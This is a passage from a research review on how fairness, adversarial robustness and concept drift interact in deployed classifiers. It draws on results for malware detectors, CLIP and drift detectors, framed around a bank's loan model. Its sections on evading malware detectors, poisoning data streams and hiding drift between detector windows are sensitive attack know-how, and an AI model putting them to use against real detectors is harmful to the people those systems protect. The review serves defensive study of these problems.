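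Suppose a model correctly classifies 95% of non-blond people of either sex, 90% of blond women and 40% of blond men. Its overall accuracy is about 94%, but its worst-group accuracy is 40%. The low accuracy on blond men also creates an equal-opportunity difference of 50 points between women and men, and makes the model fragile under shift. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) considers test data in which a spurious link is weaker or reversed. If blond men and blond women swapped shares of the data in this example, the same model's overall accuracy would fall to about 87%.

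Researchers who study shift and researchers who study fairness can therefore both use worst-group accuracy. The measure is still used on data about people. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports it on CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments in which mentions of identity groups can be the spurious feature.

However, worst-group accuracy does not measure the gap between groups. A model with 40% accuracy on every group has no gap, and a method can raise worst-group accuracy while widening the gap if it improves the other groups more. The groups also combine an attribute with a label, so a low score may partly reflect a hard class. Comparing groups with the same label, such as blond men and blond women, would rule this out.

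Very small groups also make it hard for a model to learn which features matter. According to *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025), the smallest Waterbirds group, water birds on land, has only 56 training images. The Waterbirds results of Moayeri and colleagues show that adversarial training can hurt such minorities in bird images. Separate tests are needed to determine whether it also hurts blond men or creditworthy women at the suburban branch.

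### Comparisons on real shifts

Larger comparisons show whether these effects appear outside artificial data. They often use effective robustness, which *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) defines as a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy expected from its score on the original data. If ordinary models with 65% accuracy on the original images usually reach 40% on the shifted ones, a robust model that scores 65% and 36% has an effective robustness of −4 points.

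*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found little relation between this measure and resistance to attacks. Across four natural shifts, the correlations ranged from −0.26 on ObjectNet to 0.36 on a set of video frames. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) compared 55 ImageNet models and reported a trade-off between adversarial and natural robustness among models with the same architecture.

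*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text and can classify images without task-specific training. The paper compares the original model with two versions further trained against ℓ∞ attacks, one on ImageNet and one on images and captions from the web, using the paper's own method. The table shows percentage accuracy without an attack.

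| Test images | Original CLIP | Adversarial training on ImageNet | Adversarial training on web images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.8 | 61.7 | 52.4 |
| Art and other renditions | 65.1 | 59.9 | 60.4 |
| Sketches | 39.5 | 36.9 | 37.1 |
| Photographs chosen to be difficult | 29.7 | 12.3 | 13.3 |
| ObjectNet | 33.3 | 21.5 | 22.4 |

The version trained on ImageNet improved slightly there but lost more than a third of its accuracy on ObjectNet, which would fit with it relying more on familiar backgrounds. But its accuracy fell by less than 3 points on sketches, which usually have little background, so losing the usual background does not always do much damage. The comparison also lacks a version trained further on ordinary images. Xing and colleagues note that such training can itself make CLIP less general, so training on attacked images may not have caused the whole loss.

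Adversarial training can also help. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings that each focused on one bird, then tested them on recordings from fixed outdoor microphones, which included background noise and overlapping calls. On seven test sets, adversarial training raised average precision, a score from 0 to 1, from 0.38 to 0.41 for one network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for another. On the noisiest set, the second network's score rose from 0.25 to 0.32.

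The gains tended to be larger where the shift was larger, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.43 for two kinds of attack. With only seven test sets, either correlation could be due to chance. The method also perturbed the network's weights during training, much like the fairness method of Jiang and colleagues, so the attacks on the recordings may not account for all of the gains. The networks also did not become very robust. They were trained against one-step attacks of size 0.1, but stronger attacks of half that size reduced every network's robustness score to below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacks may have helped mainly by making the training data more varied.

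The theories can fit both results. Outdoor noise changes the input without necessarily reversing a link the network had learned, so it resembles ImageNet-C more than ObjectNet. But Moayeri and colleagues' theory predicts no gain in such cases, and Wang, Pan and Wang's predicts a gain only under conditions Heinrich and colleagues did not measure. So far the theories help explain which shifts are dangerous but cannot predict how much accuracy a real model will lose or gain.

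### Does the robustness itself survive?

A shift can also weaken the protection that adversarial training provides against attacks. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 706 robust models and 23 shifts, including new photographs, fog, blur and noise. Accuracy under attack fell by an average of 18 to 27 points, depending on the dataset and the attack. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model, it fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, while accuracy without an attack fell from 93.2% to 76.0%.

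Li and colleagues report that the most robust models lose the most robustness under shift. This is true in percentage points, but the most robust models can lose a smaller proportion of their robustness. The best CIFAR-10 model in the published ranking kept 63% of its accuracy under attack when the data shifted, while the weakest one shown kept 58%, falling from 43.3% to 25.3%. For most shifts, a model's robustness on the original data predicted its robustness on the shifted data well.

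If this relationship continued to hold, even a model with perfect robustness on ImageNet would correctly classify only 43% of shifted images under attack. For ImageNet photographs with added fog, 10 more points of robustness on the original images brought only about 1 more point on the foggy ones.

Training for shift alone does not protect a model against attacks either. One method designed for damaged images was 83.5% accurate on shifted CIFAR-10 images without an attack, but 0.5% accurate under attack. A bank that needs a model to withstand both shift and attacks would have to test it with false entries in recent applications as well as old ones. These image tests change the data only once, whereas malware detectors trained to resist attacks have to handle new programs all the time.

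## Does updating a model for drift undo its adversarial robustness?

Malware detectors, which classify programs as malicious or harmless, provide the best evidence on this question. Researchers know when each program first appeared, so they can train a detector on one year's programs and test it on the next year's without simulating drift. The drift is also fast. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that Android malware detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 35.6% of other malware from that year. Without updates, they missed 63.8% of the malware from 2022, 86.6% from 2023 and 95.0% from 2024.

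*Trident* (2026) describes real malware developers who check early versions of their programs against public detection tools and revise them until no tool raises an alarm. Some of the drift in malware therefore results from evasion, and the rest has more ordinary causes. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, studied ten years of Android malware and attributed natural drift to new malware families and changed code within old ones. For example, one family that pushes unwanted adverts changed its code to cope with new limits in Android 8. Zheng and colleagues deliberately left out attackers who know how the detector works, whereas McFadden and colleagues studied both problems together.

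### Five ways to maintain a detector

McFadden and colleagues used 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about 10% of them malicious. They trained seven types of classifier, including linear models, a random forest and neural networks, on apps from 2021 or 2022 and tested them every month until the end of 2024. They repeated the experiments with ten random seeds.

To harden a detector, they used a form of adversarial training with 15 rounds:

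1. Train an attacker against the current detector. The attacker learns which changes make the detector accept a malicious app, and may use only changes that keep the app working.
2. Add the altered apps that fooled the detector to its training data, labelled as malware.
3. Retrain the detector.

To adapt a detector to drift, they updated it every month with the correct labels for the 400 new apps it was least certain about. They also tested a combined method that added a round of hardening on that month's malware to each update.

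The table gives F1 scores for detection, in percent, averaged over the test period. F1 combines the share of malware that the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. If a detector catches 40% of malware and 80% of its alarms are correct, its F1 is 2 × 40 × 80 / (40 + 80) = 53.3%. The black-box attacker sees only the detector's verdicts.

| Treatment | F1 | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
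|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| Monthly updates | 49.8 | 98.2 | 88.5 |
| Adversarial training | 29.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial training, then ordinary updates | 47.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Updates that include adversarial examples | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The first two rows show the effect of drift adaptation alone. Monthly updates nearly doubled F1 but barely hindered the attackers, even though the attackers' strategies dated from the training period. A detector that is updated to recognize new malware can therefore still be vulnerable to an old attack. *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (2025) examines the same risk in image classifiers that learn new classes in stages, and describes research on their robustness as still limited.

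A comparison of the first and third rows shows that hardening alone stopped nearly all attacks but raised F1 by only 2.8 points. The low attack success rate is misleading because it covers only malware that the detector would catch undisguised. Without updates, a detector misses most new malware, so attackers rarely need to disguise it.

The third and fourth rows show that ordinary updates raised the success rate of white-box attacks on a hardened detector from 0.1% to 19.4%, so the updates removed some of its robustness but far from all of it. The 19.4% is an average over the whole period, so the final rate may have been higher. If the rate had risen steadily from zero, it would have ended at about 39%.

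The last two rows use the same monthly schedule but differ in what the updates contain. Including adversarially altered malware cut white-box attack success from 19.4% to 0.6%. F1 was within a point of its value with ordinary updates alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. The loss of robustness therefore came from leaving altered malware out of the updates, and updating does not inevitably cause it.

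Hardening lowered average F1 in the first month from 80.4% to 74.8%, and from 78.7% to 60.8% for one linear model. Over three years without updates, however, it raised F1 for four of the seven classifiers, including that linear model. McFadden and colleagues suggest that the altered apps acted as extra malware variants, which helped the detectors recognize some later malware.

### What happens when the attackers change too

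The attackers in the drift experiment were fixed, so the results probably overstate how well the defences would work against attackers that keep learning. In a separate test on hardened detectors that were not updated, white-box attackers of the same kind succeeded 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% in the drift experiment. McFadden and colleagues did not report how well monthly hardening works against attackers that also retrain every month.

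A model can also lose its robustness without being updated, if attackers find new kinds of changes. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors against half of the changes in their collection. Attackers limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, while those with the full collection succeeded 91.3%.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) proposes a defence meant to update a deployed model quickly when a new type of attack appears, while keeping its protection against earlier types. A detector may therefore need updates for both new malware and new attacks, and each update can make earlier ones less effective.

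### Hardening a detector that aligns old and new data

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, started with a detector built for drift and tried to harden it against adversarial attacks. The detector, AdvDA, converts Windows programs into images and classifies them. It trains on labelled programs from March to May 2024, plus 500 labelled files from the latest month. Each version is then tested on the following month's malware. Between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families in this dataset had not appeared the month before.

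AdvDA works like adversarial debiasing, except that the second network tries to tell old files from new ones by the detector's internal features. Training minimizes

error on old files + 0.5 × error on new files + 0.02 × (how well the second network separates old from new).

What the detector learns from the many old labels should then carry over to the new files.

Li, Akil and Bertino hardened AdvDA by training it further on altered files. They tried this with only the new files altered and with both old and new files altered. They used two kinds of attack. The first was PGD on the file's image. The second changed the program itself while preserving what it does, and its attacker saw only the detector's scores.

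The table gives averages over five monthly tests, in percent. The last column is the share of unaltered malware each detector caught, averaged over settings that allow false alarms on 0.5%, 1% and 2% of harmless programs. All the PGD hardening in the table used changes of up to 2/255.

| Hardening | PGD success, radius 2/255 | PGD success, radius 8/255 | Program-changing attack success | Unaltered malware detected |
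|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 |
| PGD, new files only | 28.6 | 99.9 | 15.0 | 68.4 |
| PGD, old and new files | 3.2 | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 |
| Program changes, new files only | 100 | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 |
| Program changes, old and new files | 100 | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 |

Before hardening, every PGD attack succeeded, so aligning old and new data gave no protection against PGD. The program-changing attack succeeded only 12.9% of the time, compared with more than 90% against an older detector. Li, Akil and Bertino attribute the lower rate partly to the image network inside AdvDA and partly to the alignment. They did not test the same network without alignment, so they cannot say how much the drift adaptation contributed.

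Hardening against one attack gave no consistent protection against the other. PGD changes every pixel slightly, while the program-changing attack alters a few parts of the file, so the two kinds of training expose the detector to very different inputs. McFadden and colleagues' hardened detectors also resisted a different attack method, which succeeded 16.3% of the time, but both methods chose from the same collection of changes. In both studies, protection depended heavily on whether the detector had trained on the kinds of changes the attacker used.

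The protection also depended on the size of the changes. Hardening the detector with old and new files against the larger PGD attack cut that attack's success rate to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware. The six versions hardened with PGD detected 57.5% to 69.0% of it.

The detector in the last row is the worst choice in practice, even though the program-changing attack succeeds least often against it. It catches 31.3% of unaltered malware and would still catch about 97% of that malware under attack, so it would stop roughly 30% of all malware. The unhardened detector would stop about 61%, and the one hardened only on new files about 66%. These are rough estimates because the attack was tested only on malware that all nine detectors in the study caught. That left as few as 54 files in one month and excluded the borderline cases, which are probably the easiest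 to disguise.

Detection fell so far in the last row because the altered files replaced the original old malware in training. McFadden and colleagues added altered apps to the training data and kept the originals, which may partly explain why their detectors lost less. Altering the old files also took 18.4 hours per monthly update, compared with 0.76 hours for the new files alone.

Li, Akil and Bertino hardened the detector after each adaptation. They never updated it without hardening it again, so they did not measure how quickly the protection would wear off.

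### How an ordinary update removes robustness

An update can make false entries more effective without changing any past decision. Suppose a hardened loan model approves applicants when income − 0.5 × debt is above zero, with all entries in standardized units. An applicant with an income of −0.4 and a debt of 0.4 scores −0.6. Misstating each entry by up to 0.3 can raise the score by at most 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45, which is not enough for approval.

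The bank then updates the model on recent loans, in which people who work longer hours repay more often. The new rule is income − 0.5 × debt + hours. The applicant works average hours, which count as zero, so the score is still −0.6. But false entries can now raise it by 0.75, which is enough for the application to succeed. If all earlier applicants also worked average hours, the update would leave their scores unchanged. The model would then be just as accurate on old applications, even though it had become easier to fool.

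Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, designed a method around this problem. Continual learning means training one model on a series of tasks, usually without access to the earlier data. Some methods prevent forgetting by allowing only weight changes that leave the outputs for old data the same. In each layer, this requires

(old data's input to the layer) × (weight change) = 0.

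Ru and colleagues add a second condition:

(sensitivity of that input to changes in the old data) × (weight change) = 0.

In the loan example, the first condition would allow the new weight on hours, but the second would not, because it also requires the output to respond as strongly to each entry as it did before.

The second condition would rule out any change to the first layer, so Ru and colleagues gave each task its own first layer. This requires knowing which task an input belongs to, which is difficult when drift is gradual. In the other layers, their method only approximates both conditions, because meeting them exactly could prevent the network from learning anything new.

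On four image benchmarks, each with a series of ten tasks, the method preserved robustness better than combinations of existing defences and continual-learning methods. Several of those combinations forgot almost as much as plain training did, because the defence and the protection against forgetting pulled the weights in different directions. One combination resisted PGD on handwritten digits but lost much of its robustness under AutoAttack.

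Adversarial training on every new task does not fully solve this. *Towards Adversarially Robust Continual Learning* (2023) reports that networks still lose robustness on old tasks when they keep only part of the old data. This is compatible with the success of monthly hardening in the Android study, because McFadden and colleagues measured resistance to attack on each month's malware, while continual-learning studies measure it on tasks the model learned earlier. A bank mainly needs robustness on current applications, unless an old pattern returns.

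### Does the same happen in other models?

Recent work on images and language suggests that ordinary updates can reduce robustness, though mostly in models that had not first been hardened against attacks. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) adapted 231 image models to new tasks with seven methods and tracked their accuracy and robustness during training. On Caltech256, a set of images of everyday objects, accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy under a weak PGD attack rose to about 25% by step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end of training.

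Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues attribute the fall in robustness to features that predict the label but are easy for an attacker to alter. The model learns more of these features as it fits the new data, much as the loan model relies on hours, so stopping an update early might preserve some robustness. Robustness fell somewhat more slowly with methods that changed the network's attention layers than with updating every weight. However, the starting model had no adversarial training, and a hardened detector may lose robustness differently.

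*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training on a new task can also delay learning until late in training, and in some cases leaves the model little better than random guessing. In a drifting system, the data may change again before a slow update is finished.

*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, which learned six tasks in turn. The next table shows the results in points. Forgetting is the average drop from the best score on each earlier task to the final score. The attack columns average over five attacks, and the full method also limits how far the model's internal representations move between tasks.

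| Updates | Average score, no attack | Average score, under attack | Forgetting, no attack | Forgetting, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.21 | 37.47 | 3.42 | 8.78 |
| With small adversarial perturbations | 55.90 | 43.23 | 2.70 | 4.04 |
| Full method | 56.64 | 44.22 | 1.50 | 2.76 |

With ordinary updates, the model forgot more than twice as much under attack as without one. Perturbing the training examples roughly halved forgetting under attack and slightly improved performance without an attack, but required about 25% more computation. This resembles the Android result, but the benefit depended on the size of the perturbation. Forgetting without an attack was 2.70 points at a size of 0.10, 6.04 at 0.15, and 1.55 at 0.30. Each task had only 200 test examples, so some of this variation could be noise.

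Test-time adaptation instead adjusts a model to unlabelled inputs as they arrive. It can make up for accuracy that adversarial training loses on damaged images. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023), adversarially trained ImageNet models were about 10% less accurate than a standard model on such images, but about as accurate as the standard model when all of them could adapt.

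Adaptation can also be the defence. *R-TPT* (2025) and *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) adjust CLIP's text prompts for each image, using several modified copies of that image. On ImageNet and shifted versions of it, the second method averaged 35.8% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.3% for plain CLIP, and its accuracy without an attack was similar to that of other methods. Each adjustment applies to only one image, so the adjustments do not accumulate and reduce earlier robustness as monthly updates can.

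Such gains may shrink if the attacker knows about the adaptation. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that a similar defence raised accuracy under attack by 36 points, assuming an attacker who knows the model's weights but not what happens at test time. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) explains that when a model instead adapts to a whole batch of inputs at once, an attacker who controls some of them can change its predictions for other people's inputs.

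## What happens when an attacker causes or hides the drift?

Evasion causes some of the drift in malware, and an attacker can also target the way a model adapts. A drift detector compares recent data with older data, but the comparison doesn't show why they differ. Suppose applicants whom a bank's model rates as risky suddenly start repaying. The economy may have improved, or fraudsters may be building a good record for their false profiles. The bank risks training its model on false data if it updates, and keeping an outdated model if it doesn't. If the detector discounts unusual data, the model will adapt to false data less often but miss real changes more often.

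### Drift that depends on the classifier

Most research on drift assumes that the data change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) studies drift caused by evasion, where this assumption fails. Attackers probe the deployed model and change only the malicious cases, in whatever way gets them accepted. The drift therefore depends on which model is deployed.

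In Sethi and Kantardzic's example, each case has two features. Legitimate cases are (1, 1) and malicious ones are (0, 0). If the model uses both features, an attacker who probes it learns to submit (1, 1), which looks like a legitimate case. If the model uses only the first feature, probing gives no information about the second, so some attacks will be (1, 0), which a defender can recognize. A model with fewer features may be slightly easier to fool, but Sethi and Kantardzic accept this because the defender can detect the attack and retrain. The usual advice for resisting attacks is to use as many informative features as possible, so robustness and coping with drift conflict here.

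Their method divides the features between two models. One makes the decisions, while the other stays hidden and serves only as a check. After each case, the method updates the rate at which the models disagree:

new rate = (N − 1)/N × old rate + 1/N × (1 if they disagree, 0 if they agree).

The detector raises an alarm when the models' disagreement rate is more than three standard deviations from normal. Experts then label the next N cases, and the models retrain only if accuracy has fallen. Suppose N is 500 and the models normally disagree on 4% of cases, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If an attack makes them disagree on half of all new cases, the rate passes 7% and triggers the alarm after 34 cases.

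Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attacks on four datasets. In each stream of 20,000 cases, attackers probed the model and then attacked from the halfway point, discarding attempts that seemed likely to land near the decision boundary. The margin-based detector monitors how many cases fall near that boundary. The table gives average accuracy over the stream, in percent.

| Data | No updating | Margin-based detector | Two models | Every case labelled |
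|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 74.2 | 74.2 | 93.7 | 95.7 |
| Mouse movements of humans and bots | 74.3 | 73.9 | 96.5 | 97.7 |
| Phishing websites | 68.9 | 68.5 | 91.3 | 93.8 |
| Handwritten digits | 71.9 | 71.7 | 92.9 | 95.6 |

The margin-based detector missed all four attacks because the attackers avoided the region it monitored. The two-model method caught all four and needed labels for only 2.5% of cases.

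However, the simulated attackers did not know about the hidden model. The legitimate cases never changed, so the tests cannot show whether the method separates attacks from natural drift. A natural change that mainly affected one model's features would also increase disagreement between the models. The version in the table redivides the features after each attack, which could gradually reveal the hidden ones. Keeping the original division lowered accuracy by about 2.4 points on average.

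### Poisoned records and poisoned concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, consider attackers who add false data to the stream a model learns from. They distinguish poisoned instances from poisoned concepts. Poisoned instances are individual records with wrong labels or altered features, such as a few defaults recorded as repayments. These records can slow or distort adaptation, but Korycki and Krawczyk do not expect them to cause a false alarm. A poisoned concept is a set of false records that fit together like a real new pattern, such as hundreds of invented borrowers with the same profile. It can trigger an update when nothing has changed or cancel out a real change. Filters for unusual records do little to stop a poisoned concept because its records resemble one another.

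Their detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that compresses each case and then tries to reconstruct it. It works on small batches:

1. Measure the average reconstruction error of the new batch.
2. Fit a straight line to the recent averages to find their trend.
3. Test whether the previous trend helps to predict the new one, and raise an alarm if it does not.
4. Train the network on the batch, so that it follows the stream.

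The reconstruction error is the square root of the summed squared differences between the original and the reconstruction. Suppose a borrower has features 1 and 0 and the label "repaid", coded as two numbers, 1 for repaid and 0 for defaulted. If the network reconstructs these four numbers as 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2, the error is √0.13 = 0.36. If the pattern changes and the network reconstructs similar borrowers as 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.7, the error rises to √1.59 = 1.26.

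Two additions protect the network from poisoned data. One limits how far extreme training examples can move its weights, and the other switches off inputs that a built-in noise model marks as probably corrupted.

To compare detectors, Korycki and Krawczyk define the relative loss of robustness:

(performance on clean data − performance under attack) / performance on clean data.

If accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the relative loss is 0.2, so lower scores should be better, but Korycki and Krawczyk's results treat higher scores as better. Their printed formula for averaging over five levels of attack also cannot give more than 0.2, while the published scores reach 0.95. The scores may instead be the share of performance that remained under attack, since they are lower for the attacks that Korycki and Krawczyk describe as more harmful. It is safest to use the scores only to rank the detectors.

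Korycki and Krawczyk ran their tests on 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million records. They either gave 5% to 25% of the records random wrong labels or added 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 records each. The table averages the published scores over the 12 streams, and higher scores are better.

| Detector | Wrong labels | False concepts | Wrong labels, 5–30% of cases labelled | False concepts, 5–30% of cases labelled |
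|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five standard detectors | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Korycki and Krawczyk's detector | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The detector ranked first on every stream in all four tests. Of the two protections, limiting extreme cases worked better against wrong labels, raising the average score from 0.58 to 0.71, while the noise model raised it to 0.65. The noise model worked better against false concepts, raising the score from 0.35 to 0.60, while limiting extreme cases raised it to 0.48. But random wrong labels resemble careless record-keeping more than a planned attack, and no simulated attacker tried to exploit the detector's design.

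### Attacking a classifier and its drift detector together

A drift detector can make evasion harder, because an altered input has to get past both the classifier and the detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) tested this with Windows programs and Android apps in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. In most of their tests, analysts inspect the 500 files from a month that the detector ranks as most drifted, which is about 8% of the Windows files or 12% of the Android ones. An attack succeeds only if the classifier labels the malware harmless and the detector doesn't rank it among those 500.

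The attackers knew 10% of the training data and used it to build their own models. They then looked for a single set of changes that would disguise any malware, and they could add to a file but not remove anything. Larger changes raised the success rate against the Windows classifier alone from 78% to 100%. When the attack also had to get past CADE, one of the two drift detectors, increasing changes that were already large could lower the success rate.

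CADE compresses each file and measures its distance from the centre of the harmless files and the centre of the malicious ones. Large changes gave files values unlike anything in the training data, so they landed far from both centres and looked drifted. The other detector, Transcendent, measures distance from the boundary between the two classes, so it can treat a file far on the harmless side as typical even if no real harmless file looks like it. Changes designed against an ordinary classifier therefore worked better against Transcendent than against CADE.

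Yang and colleagues also tested backdoor attacks that planted the pattern in harmless training files. Poisoning more files did not always help the attacker. In one Windows test, increasing the poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 raised success against the classifier from 87% to 91%, but it also moved the disguised malware further from the centre of CADE's harmless class, from a distance of 1.15 to 2.33. CADE's network has to reconstruct every poisoned file, and it had too little room near the centre to keep them apart. With a larger network, the distance did not grow.

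These results don't show that a drift detector stops a determined attacker, because the attackers designed each set of changes against either a classifier or a CADE-like model, never both. An attack designed against both might do better.

### Changes that fall between the windows

Most detectors compare data from two periods, or windows. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) proved in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that some changes are invisible to such a detector, however much data it has. Suppose the bank compares the latest 30 days with the 30 days before, and false applications arrive only on the last five days of each 30-day cycle. Every window then contains five such days, so the detector finds no difference.

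If f(t) is the share of data that comes from the false source at time t, the change stays hidden when

average of f over one window = average of f over the other

for every pair of windows the detector compares. With two neighbouring windows of equal length that slide forward together, this happens exactly when f repeats with a period equal to the window length. A detector has no such gap only if the condition forces f to be constant, and if its test can pick up any difference between two windows. Some tests cannot. One that checks each feature separately will miss a change in how income and debt go together.

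Hinder and colleagues confirmed the prediction in simulations. A detector that compared new data with a fixed set of 100 early cases missed a repeating change, but one that used 150 found it. Combining detectors with different windows therefore helps. If the bank ran one detector with 30-day windows and another with 31-day windows, in theory only patterns that repeat every day could escape both.

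The same gap can be useful. In a water network, a detector with one-day windows reacted to weekends, while one with one-week windows ignored them and mainly detected a leak. A bank could use one-month windows to ignore paydays, but it would also miss fraud that followed the same monthly cycle.

### Drift masked by the model's own updates

Drift can go undetected even without an attacker. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) studied an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that learns from every case and replaces outdated trees. A separate monitor tracks the forest's errors with CUSUM, the running total that *KAISEN* applies to gaps between subgroups. Each wrong prediction counts as 1 and each correct one as 0. Suppose a change raises the error rate from 10% to 40%, and the allowance is 1 percentage point. The total grows by about 0.29 per case, so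 it takes about 86 cases to reach an alarm threshold of 25. If the forest recovers after 60 cases, the total peaks at about 17 and no alarm sounds.

The forest adapts faster to large changes than to moderate ones, so the monitor can miss large changes more often. With a threshold of 25, it caught 92% of changes that raised the error rate by about 33 points, but only 4% of changes that raised it by 50 points. A threshold of 8 worked for most changes but caused many false alarms when the data were noisy.

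Ordinary learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in errors, so preventing the forest from replacing trees solved only part of the problem. In one test with a threshold of 50, preventing replacement raised detections from 0 to 49 out of 100.

On simulated financial data, a CUSUM-type monitor detected none of 1,080 changes when applied to the adaptive forest, but 913 when applied to a forest without this adaptation. However, after the most severe change in a separate test, the forest without adaptation was about 24 points less accurate. A detector that compares two windows of errors detected 1,063 of the 1,080 changes even with the adaptive forest. On one real stream of insect-sensor data, the adaptive forest instead caused too many alarms, 86 for a single change.

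A missed alarm can matter even if the model has already recovered, because a bank might rely on the alarm to start a fraud investigation or a new fairness audit. If false repayment records caused the change, the model would recover by fitting those records, and an error rate calculated from them would look normal.

### Missed drift and protected groups

None of these five studies reports false alarms or missed drift by protected group, though their results suggest that smaller groups could be at a disadvantage. In Minato and colleagues' synthetic tests, no threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate could reliably catch a rise in the error rate of less than 12 percentage points. If the bank monitored only its overall error rate, a change affecting only women, who are a third of its applicants, would have to raise their error rate by 36 points to reach that limit, compared with 18 points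 for a change affecting only men. The bank could monitor each sex separately, but evidence about women would take twice as long to collect because half as many women as men apply.

Protection against poisoning could add to this problem. The false concepts in Korycki and Krawczyk's tests were sets of 250 related records, and a real change confined to a small group could look much the same. A detector that discounts such clusters might delay the update the group needs. But the bank still has good reason to be careful with these records, because poisoning a small group's data can especially harm a fair learner.

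A direct test would add the same drift to one group at a time and compare the delays, missed changes and false alarms. The bank account fraud data would suit this, since Deho and colleagues have already used them to study fairness by age. Minato and colleagues found almost no natural rise in errors in the same data, so researchers would have to add the drift themselves.

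## Has anyone studied all three together, and why is it rare?

A bank needs its loan model to be fair, hard to fool and up to date, but none of the experiments so far measured all three. Five keyword searches of a large preprint archive also found no study that measures group disparity, adversarial robustness and performance under concept drift in one system. The search was small and covered only one source, so such a study may exist elsewhere. The closest results were tests of large language models that cover fairness, attacks and distribution shift, but the shift is usually in writing style rather than over time.

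### The nearest measurements

*DecodingTrust* (2023) is an early example. Of the models it compared, GPT-4 was the most robust to attacks and to shifted text, while Llama 2 did best on fairness.

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, tested 121 language models on nine properties, including these three:

- Adversarial robustness is accuracy on language tasks, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative, after an attacker has changed the wording.
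- Robustness to shift is accuracy at judging positive and negative texts rewritten in Shakespearean, biblical or other styles, or with added typing errors.
- Fairness is the average of four tests. In one, the model predicts incomes from Adult Income records, and the score depends on how weakly its answers are associated with attributes such as sex and race. The others cover stereotypes, gendered language and ideological preferences.

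The two kinds of robustness had a correlation of 0.75 across models. Both tests include judging whether texts are positive or negative, so a model good at this task will tend to do well on both. In the published scores for 42 of the models, the correlation between fairness and adversarial robustness is about 0.4, or 0.7 without two models whose robustness collapsed. The smallest models tend to score poorly on both, so the correlation does not mean that making a model fairer would make it more robust.

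One of the two collapsed models is a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to imitate text written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. It scored 2.6 under attack, compared with 56.9 for the original, and 10.0 on shifted text, compared with 79.4. Its fairness score was 59.3, compared with 65.7. The smaller drop in fairness may be partly because a model whose answers don't depend on the input can look fair, like the bank that approves everyone.

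Other researchers measured all three properties after compressing a model to save memory, and found that compression can harm one property while preserving or improving another. In *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used two methods to store the weights of Llama 2 13B in fewer bits. With one method at 3 bits, fairness on Adult Income stayed high, but robustness to attacks and shifted text fell sharply. With the other, fairness fell while both kinds of robustness held up. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) found that another kind of compression improved adversarial robustness but harmed fairness.

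None of these studies applied a fairness method, adversarial training or drift adaptation and then measured the other two properties. In *Generalizing Trust* (2025), Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues trained language models with a fairness penalty, with adversarial examples, and with random noise meant to help on shifted text. But they used a different dataset for each property and did not report cross-effects, such as how the fairness penalty affected robustness.

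Some work on classifiers addresses two of the three problems. Sharma and colleagues built FEAMOE to stay fair under drift, and they name drift in adversarial robustness as future work. A 2025 fraud-detection framework addresses class imbalance, drift and attacks, but not group disparity.

Runtime monitors from the same year use one method to check both robustness and individual fairness while a model is in use, since both require similar outputs for similar inputs. This check can miss disparities between groups. If creditworthy women's applications all differ from creditworthy men's, a model could reject many more of the women without treating similar applicants differently.

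### Do the frameworks for interactions cover drift?

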